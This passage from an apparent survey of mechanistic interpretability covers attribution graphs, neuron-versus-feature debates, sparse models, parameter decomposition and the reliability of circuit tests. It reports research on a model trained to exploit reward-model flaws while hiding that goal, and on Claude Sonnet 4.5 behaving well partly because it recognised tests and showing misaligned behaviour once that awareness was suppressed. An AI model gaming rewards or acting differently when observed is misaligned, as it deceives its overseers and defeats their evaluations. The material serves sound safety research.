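Other features can also lead the model to say that it doesn't know. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a graph for a prompt that tells the model it is a preschool student. Features for young children strengthen "I don't know" features, and the model fails to give the square root of 27, although it can otherwise do so.

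Lindsey et al. also studied a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. A feature for those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one unwanted habit, adding a verse about the poem the model had just written, from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew the model's hidden goal, so the test was easier than a real audit would be.

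### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The evidence that a mechanism exists in one of these cases is much stronger than the evidence for how common it is.

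Error nodes can hide the important part of a computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not use the graph to trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also show only active features by default. The "can't answer" circuit depends on some features being switched off, so the researchers had to compare known and unknown names to find it.

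Features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made this problem worse. Grouping features by hand helps on a single prompt but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

To check the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn from the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in both the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

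Perhaps the most serious gap comes from freezing attention patterns. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why a head attended to that word. An analysis of induction heads in a two-layer model explains more about why heads attend to particular words.

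### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap at Anthropic. They wrote the residual stream at the attending and attended positions as sums of features, which turns the attention score into a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, (v_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK} v_j) + \text{terms with constants and errors}.$$

Each term measures how much feature *i* at the attending position and feature *j* at the other position together raise or lower the score. Researchers can then list the pairs with the largest terms.

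Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. With transcoders, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers the edge spans. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear, a problem that transcoders had solved.

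On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by attending from it to "Aunt". Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the important heads made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This resembles the textbook induction circuit, except that the match involves the category of a word as well as its identity. On "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", one pair of features matches the word "Mary" and another matches names of aunts, and the two pairs contribute independently.

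The method also helped explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The original graph had shown only that "B" on the answer list promotes "B" in the answer. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads generally tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the prompt asks for a choice. Moving these features from one option to another changed the model's answer. Lieberum and colleagues had not explained what distinguishes the right option from the others in Chinchilla.

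This approach explains attention scores better than it explains attention, since a head may attend to one word only because another has a low score. The list of pairs contains the necessary information, but nobody had an automatic way to pick out the important negative pairs.

Long texts are a separate problem because the number of nodes grows with every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from features that summarise a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, a system prompt had 12 paragraphs of instructions, and each of eight questions targeted one of them. Each time, the targeted paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral question. The test is fairly easy, since Claude wrote the questions to match particular paragraphs.

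### Open tools and replications

Few people outside Anthropic can examine Claude's internals, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. Their library, *circuit-tracer*, uses ready-made transcoders to build a graph that users can view, label and test by changing features.

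Readers can also explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia, where researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published replications and extensions of the work. These involve people and models from outside Anthropic, but they are not fully independent because Anthropic took part.

Interpreting the graphs is still slow. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of labelling activations by hand, and then a method that automates some of this work. The method runs related prompts and compares how the features in a graph respond, which helps show what the features have in common.

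Labels based on the text that activates a feature can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent "green" and are active when a user asks for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature's outgoing connections led mostly to features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the user asked for the code for green.

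To test this more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random ranking would average 0.5. With only example texts, the model scored 0.457. Adding outgoing connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Connections help identify what a feature does, but similar features remain hard to tell apart.

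The compute needed to train transcoders is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They note that the rest of their procedure works with ordinary neurons as nodes, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers may not need to train a second network.

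## Circuits in neurons, in sparse models and in weights

Researchers can also look for circuits without training a dictionary of features. They can train the language model itself to be easier to interpret, go back to analyzing the neurons of ordinary models, or split a model's weights into simpler pieces.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept across many dimensions of the residual stream.

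They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for the smallest set of nodes that could achieve a loss of 0.15 (a typical probability of about 86% for the right token) with all other nodes mean-ablated. Each node is a single neuron, a single entry in an attention head's query, key or value, or a single dimension that some part of the model reads from or writes to. An edge is one nonzero weight.

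One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening quote, so it marks where the string begins. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the string uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote and raises the logit of the matching one.

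The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to different things.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. With invented numbers, let the signal be 1 on every open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and let the threshold be 0.15:

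| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, so this weakness isn't specific to sparse training.

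Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser lowers capability, while making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability. The team had not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and doubted that such models would ever match the best dense ones.

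Even in these models, harder tasks have messier circuits. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts omitted from the simplified account add another 1,217. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for interpreting such models without first choosing a task. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of dense models.

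A readable circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model works the same way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the signal for quote type in a sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked signals in a four-layer model, but the method could eventually show which parts of a sparse circuit have counterparts in a dense model.

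### Using the neurons of ordinary models

Many researchers had given up on neurons as nodes because circuits made of neurons seemed much larger than circuits made of learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, argues that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. The neurons' own activations are a more natural choice because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

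This change alone made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller on the subject–verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. It freezes the non-linear parts of the model at their values on the current prompt and computes one gradient, instead of averaging ten. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

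The Transluce team also repeated the experiment on the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 of them with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

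This is good evidence that neurons can play specific causal roles, though the choice of 23 from 257 makes the result look tidier than it is. A small set of neurons can also have very many connections. When the researchers selected edges as well, the circuit for the agreement task needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

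### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. He reconsidered a circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car detector feeds neurons that mainly detect dogs. They had taken it as evidence that the network stores "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He considers the connections ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

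He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Zoom In* considered and rejected the idea that it detects something they share. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both.

The most informative new evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but added later improvements to its architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car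 where a larger network has several. These results are strong evidence that the original network's size did not make its last layer hard to interpret, but they don't rule out superposition in language models, which have to store far more than the 1,000 image categories InceptionV1 distinguishes.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have large positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figure of under 2% for GPT-2 mentioned earlier came from a project he had started at OpenAI.

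Much of this difference may come from the different criteria used. The OpenAI project measured how well a short explanation predicted a neuron's activity, whereas the new estimate is based on whether the things that activate a pole belong together. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". That phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

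This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to refute unless researchers set limits on what counts as related, because almost any two concepts have some connection and an analyst looking for one will often find it.

### Objections and further measurements

MIT Technology Review collected several critical responses. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the early work on causal abstraction, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He also wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer people hostile to the field. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed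 the overall outlook. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. We can know that one neuron responds to Colorado and another to tornadoes without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

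Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. They report three main results:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.
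- Most neurons have a single function, or one that matters far more than the others, judging by which earlier neurons activate them and which later neurons use their output.
- From short descriptions written by AI agents, a model could tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage, rather than on random text, with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

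The detection test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles a neuron's subject. The simulation is more demanding because the description has to predict the activations well enough for the rest of the model to use the predicted values. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. Their paper provides substantial evidence for its claim, but only in one model.

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested the first result more widely in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had not pruned one expert,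 which processes every token. If that expert is counted, the model Goodfire studied kept about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the pruned experts.

These counts cover everything a model does on a token, so they don't contradict findings of small circuits for particular behaviours. They suggest that a complete account gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron remains easy to describe. inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the part that decides which expert receives each token. The group has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire studied.

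In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about the Gospel writer and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results address one worry about polysemanticity, though an analyst still needs to know all the contexts in which a neuron like the "John" neuron is active.

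### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons exist only in MLP layers, so they can't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. Parameter decomposition applies to both kinds of layer because it splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes in one direction, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

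A matrix has many such decompositions, and the method looks for one in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. As an invented example, take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&1\\ 1&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2\\ 2&2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1\\ -1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the model only receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), only one of these pieces affects each input, because the other maps it to zero. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also give two rank-one pieces, but both would affect every input. The better pieces don't correspond to individual weights, so an analyst reading the matrix entry by entry would miss them.

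*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), from Apollo Research, introduced the first version of the method, which required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute, is more reliable, and recovers known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that version to small transformers.

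The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, uses a stricter test. A second network estimates each piece's importance *g*, from 0 to 1, at each token. The method then multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with *g* = 1 always stays intact, while a piece with *g* = 0 can be removed wholly or partly. The output should stay the same whatever values $\xi$ takes for the different pieces. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. The earlier version chose $\xi$ at random, whereas this one also searches for the combination that does the most damage. It can remove the part of the matrix that the pieces fail to reconstruct, too. Attribution graphs, by contrast, keep such errors in place as error nodes.

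Goodfire and its collaborators applied this version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Under standard training, the method reconstructed the model better than transcoders did for the same number of active components, and its components were about as interpretable. In the second layer, a query component that responds to forms of "to be" interacts with a key component to detect phrases such as "it is". As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

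The method may not work on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that the adversarial method's components become uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing them. Parameter decomposition tests its components more strictly than the other approaches do, but so far it has the least evidence from realistic models.

### Evidence that would decide among them

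A fair comparison of neurons, learned features and weight components would use the same model, behaviours and attribution method for all three. It would count edges as well as nodes, and include the error terms. The Transluce study did part of this for neurons and sparse autoencoders. It also notes that Ameisen and colleagues did not report how their attribution graphs would change if neurons replaced the cross-layer transcoder. On present evidence, a learned dictionary should outperform the model's own neurons to justify the extra training and the reconstruction errors.

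Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Success at either task doesn't establish what the basic units of computation are, since a useful detector can combine many of them.

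The dispute about superposition needs a different experiment. If superposition is common, researchers should find many cases where later parts of a model recover one concept from a combination of neurons used mainly for unrelated ones. Removing that combination should impair the model's use of the concept. If recursive generalisation is the better account, snapshots from training should show a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs developing from a common one. People who don't know which theory a neuron is supposed to support should judge whether its jobs are related, using criteria fixed in advance. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% estimate.

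For any of these units, the most convincing result would be a correct prediction about text that wasn't used to find the circuit, such as the prediction that a long list would make a model close too few brackets.

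## How far circuit explanations can be trusted and used

Researchers have tested few published circuits by using them to predict what a model does on new text. For most, the main evidence is a faithfulness score, and several groups have examined how much one can conclude from such a score. Two of the laboratories that did most to develop circuit analysis have moved much of their effort to other work.

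### One circuit, several scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices in an ablation experiment. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. The experimenter also decides whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies, including those on gender bias, IOI and greater-than, and found that no two made the same six choices.

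Miller and colleagues mainly examined the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of heads with particular connections, but ablated whole heads when they measured its faithfulness. Miller and colleagues tested the connections instead and varied other choices in the measurement. They found that the faithfulness score was highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes, and got similar results for a circuit that completes Python documentation and one that recalls athletes' sports.

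The "Nobel Peace" circuit described earlier shows how this can happen. Its neuron C combines A ("Nobel") and B ("Peace") and adds 6 to the logit difference. B's direct edge to the output subtracts 2, so the total is 4. Suppose an analyst finds all three nodes but overlooks the direct edge.

| What the overlooked edge carries during the test | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal value, because the test ablates only whole nodes | 6 − 2 = 4 | 100% |
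| Its value on "World Peace" | 6 − 2 = 4 | 100% |
| Its average over prompts, half of which end in "Peace" | 6 − 1 = 5 | 125% |
| Its value on "World Bank" | 6 − 0 = 6 | 150% |
| Zero | 6 − 0 = 6 | 150% |

Ablating nodes can't reveal the mistake, because every node is in the proposed circuit. Using "World Peace" as the corrupted prompt can't reveal it either, because B has the same value there as on the original prompt. All five scores are correct, but they measure different things. The circuit explains what "Nobel" contributes, which is all that "World Peace" tests, but not what "Peace" contributes, which "World Bank" also tests.

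The method used to test whether a circuit is sufficient can also affect the result. An experimenter can corrupt everything outside the circuit, or can run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations. In the second method, the restored activations also travel along connections that the circuit leaves out, and those connections may help produce the right answer.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, so a score such as 87% means little unless the researcher says what replaced the ablated parts. They don't recommend a single correct ablation. A circuit whose score hardly changes under several reasonable ablations has better support than one that scores higher but was tested with only one.

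### Models with known circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a behavior in GPT-2, so when a proposed circuit does badly on a test, either the circuit or the test may be at fault. In 2023, DeepMind researchers released Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLP layers can do.

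A program that reverses a list, for example, first computes the list's length *n*. At each position *i*, counting from zero, it then computes *n* − 1 − *i*, and an attention head copies the token from the resulting position. For the list "a b c d", position 1 gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the head copies "c". The head must be able to attend to later positions. Since the compiler decides where each variable goes, researchers know the correct circuit before they start.

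Compiled models have a much cleaner structure than trained ones. There is no reason to expect them to contain backup heads, or neurons that also perform unrelated functions learned from internet text. A discovery method that fails on compiled models is probably faulty, but one that succeeds on them may still fail on GPT-2.

### Testing circuits as hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used two Tracr circuits alongside four that researchers had found in trained transformers. They turned the idea of a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

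- **Equivalence.** On randomly chosen prompts, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the probability that Δ is positive should be within a small tolerance of one half.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its scores from prompt to prompt should therefore be unrelated to the full model's.
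- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing one that the circuit doesn't need. To create unneeded edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges at a time.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
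| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two best-known circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test. These failures are less damaging than they look, partly because the equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on 90% of prompts fails, while one that scores far too high on half of them and far too low on the other half passes. An analyst who wants an approximate account would prefer the first circuit.

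The tests are also lenient because each one assumes that the circuit has the ideal property and looks for evidence against it. A bad circuit can therefore pass if it is tested on too few prompts.

Shi and colleagues also ran more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal one. By this standard, the circuits from trained models were far from random subnetworks. But for two of them, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model. This suggests that the researchers who found these circuits had identified parts that matter but included more edges than necessary.

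### Several explanations of one network

Even if an explanation passed every test, others might pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They tried the two usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start with an algorithm and then look for a part of the network that matches it. Neither gave a unique answer, because several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and different algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network.

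An invented example shows how quickly the candidates multiply. A network has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. It has two kinds of neuron:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

The network answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above 0.5. If it instead contains two copies of each neuron and adds up all four contributions, there are 16 ways to choose which neurons to keep, with the rest set to zero. Seven of these choices give the right answer on every input. Four of the seven keep only two neurons, and some of these pairs have no neuron in common.

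Each of the small circuits also has at least two readings. On one reading, $h_1$ counts the inputs that are 1, and the network subtracts twice the "both" signal. On another, $h_1$ means "at least one", and the network computes "at least one but not both". These readings agree on all four inputs, but an intervention can distinguish them. Setting $h_1$ to 2 while holding $h_2$ at 0 doubles the total, as the counting reading predicts.

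The choice of explanation matters to anyone who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour, even if all the explanations predict the same outputs. Deleting one of the two-neuron circuits leaves another that can still produce the behaviour. The completeness test is meant to detect such backups, but in this case only the whole network passes it.

### The subspace illusion

Patching usually replaces the whole activation of a head or layer, but researchers looking for a single variable often patch only one direction in it. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that this can make a direction seem to store information that the model stores elsewhere.

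A network might receive a number *x*, set three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and output the third unit plus twice the second. Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first also equals *x* but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now patch the direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with *x* = 3 into a run with *x* = 1:

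$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + v\,v^{\mathsf T}(h_{\text{source}} - h) = (1,0,1) + (1,1,0) = (2,1,1).$$

The output is 1 + 2×1 = 3, as if *x* had been 3. An analyst would conclude that *v* stores *x*, although the model never uses *v*. The patch read the difference from the idle first unit and wrote half of it into the second, giving that unit a value that no real input produces.

Makelov and colleagues reported the effect in the IOI task and in factual recall. They linked it to the puzzle that editing a layer can change a fact even when tracing finds no sign of the fact there. They did not reject the method, and gave an IOI example in which previous circuit analysis supported the direction that patching had found. To check a direction, they remove the part that later layers ignore. In the earlier example, this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

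Wu and colleagues replied that this notion of an illusion is too broad. They argued that it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, so the check can rule out explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The example is mathematically correct, so the dispute is about how often such cases arise and how to recognise them. One easy check is to patch the whole component. If that has no effect but patching one direction within it has a large effect, the large effect probably comes from an unnatural combination of values. In the example, copying the first two units in full gives (3, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the full patch doesn't change the output.

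### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which parts of a model matter. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests a claim about what each part does. The researcher states what information each part carries, then replaces its activation with one from a random prompt for which that information is the same. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis receive activations from unrelated prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

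Under the correct hypothesis for the "Nobel Peace" circuit, A's signal can come from "Nobel laureate", B's signal to C from "World Peace", and the value on B's direct edge from a third prompt, such as "Inner Peace". The logit difference stays at 4 with these replacements. If the hypothesis is instead that C detects only "Nobel", C's activation can come from "Nobel laureate", where it is 0, and the difference drops to −2. If half of the sampled "Nobel" prompts continue with "Peace", the average difference is 1 instead of 4, and the hypothesis fails. Knocking out C would have shown only that it was important, which both hypotheses predict.

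Causal scrubbing resembles the interchange interventions used to test causal abstraction. Interchange interventions mostly swap in activations that should change the answer in a predictable way, whereas scrubbing swaps in activations that should leave the answer unchanged.

Because B acts through two routes and each needs its own random prompt, the experimenter has to test every path through the model separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test intractable, and they left it out of their experiments. The test also favors vague hypotheses. A hypothesis that every part depends on the entire prompt permits no swaps, so it passes perfectly without explaining anything.

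### Where a circuit ends

These tests all require a proposed circuit, but researchers have no agreed way to decide which components belong in one. For example, zero ablation makes the first MLP layer look like part of the induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues transplanted, because the layer supplies a constant that the previous-token heads depend on. Mean ablation would preserve that constant, so a researcher using it on the same model could leave the layer out.

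In practice, the effect-size threshold and the choice of prompts usually determine which components count as part of a circuit. Both are part of the experimental design, and changing either one changes which components are included.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, considers whether training could define a circuit's boundary instead. The pseudonymous author had pictured circuits as competing units that gradient descent keeps or discards, and had treated the exact definition of a circuit as a detail to fill in later. The essay concludes that this definition is the main problem, because the picture's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit. It tentatively proposes looking for parts that training selects together, so that the boundary would depend on the model's history and not on an analyst's choice of prompts. The essay presents this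 as an incomplete synthesis. Heads that serve several tasks would also be hard to fit into it, since training may preserve them for several reasons at once.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say they were disappointed by the progress of the ambitious work, their own included. They name several obstacles to anything near a complete account of a model:

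- superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers
- the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders, which show no sign of going away
- self-repair, which prevents clean measurements of what a part does
- long chains of reasoning, tool use and conversations, which make the computation far more complicated than the choice of one token
- the cost of models designed to be interpretable, which remains too high for the most capable systems

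The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. It now considers this a tactical mistake, because nobody could say how much a slightly smaller reconstruction error mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

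The team's preferred example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. This required very little understanding of the model's internal computation. The researchers made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

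A DeepMind team proposes choosing a concrete task on current models that tracks a more distant safety goal, and trying simple methods on it first. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years. It describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several". It does not call for this work to stop and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time, but claims that one additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks.

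### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic followed a year later. Its interpretability team had for most of its history aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

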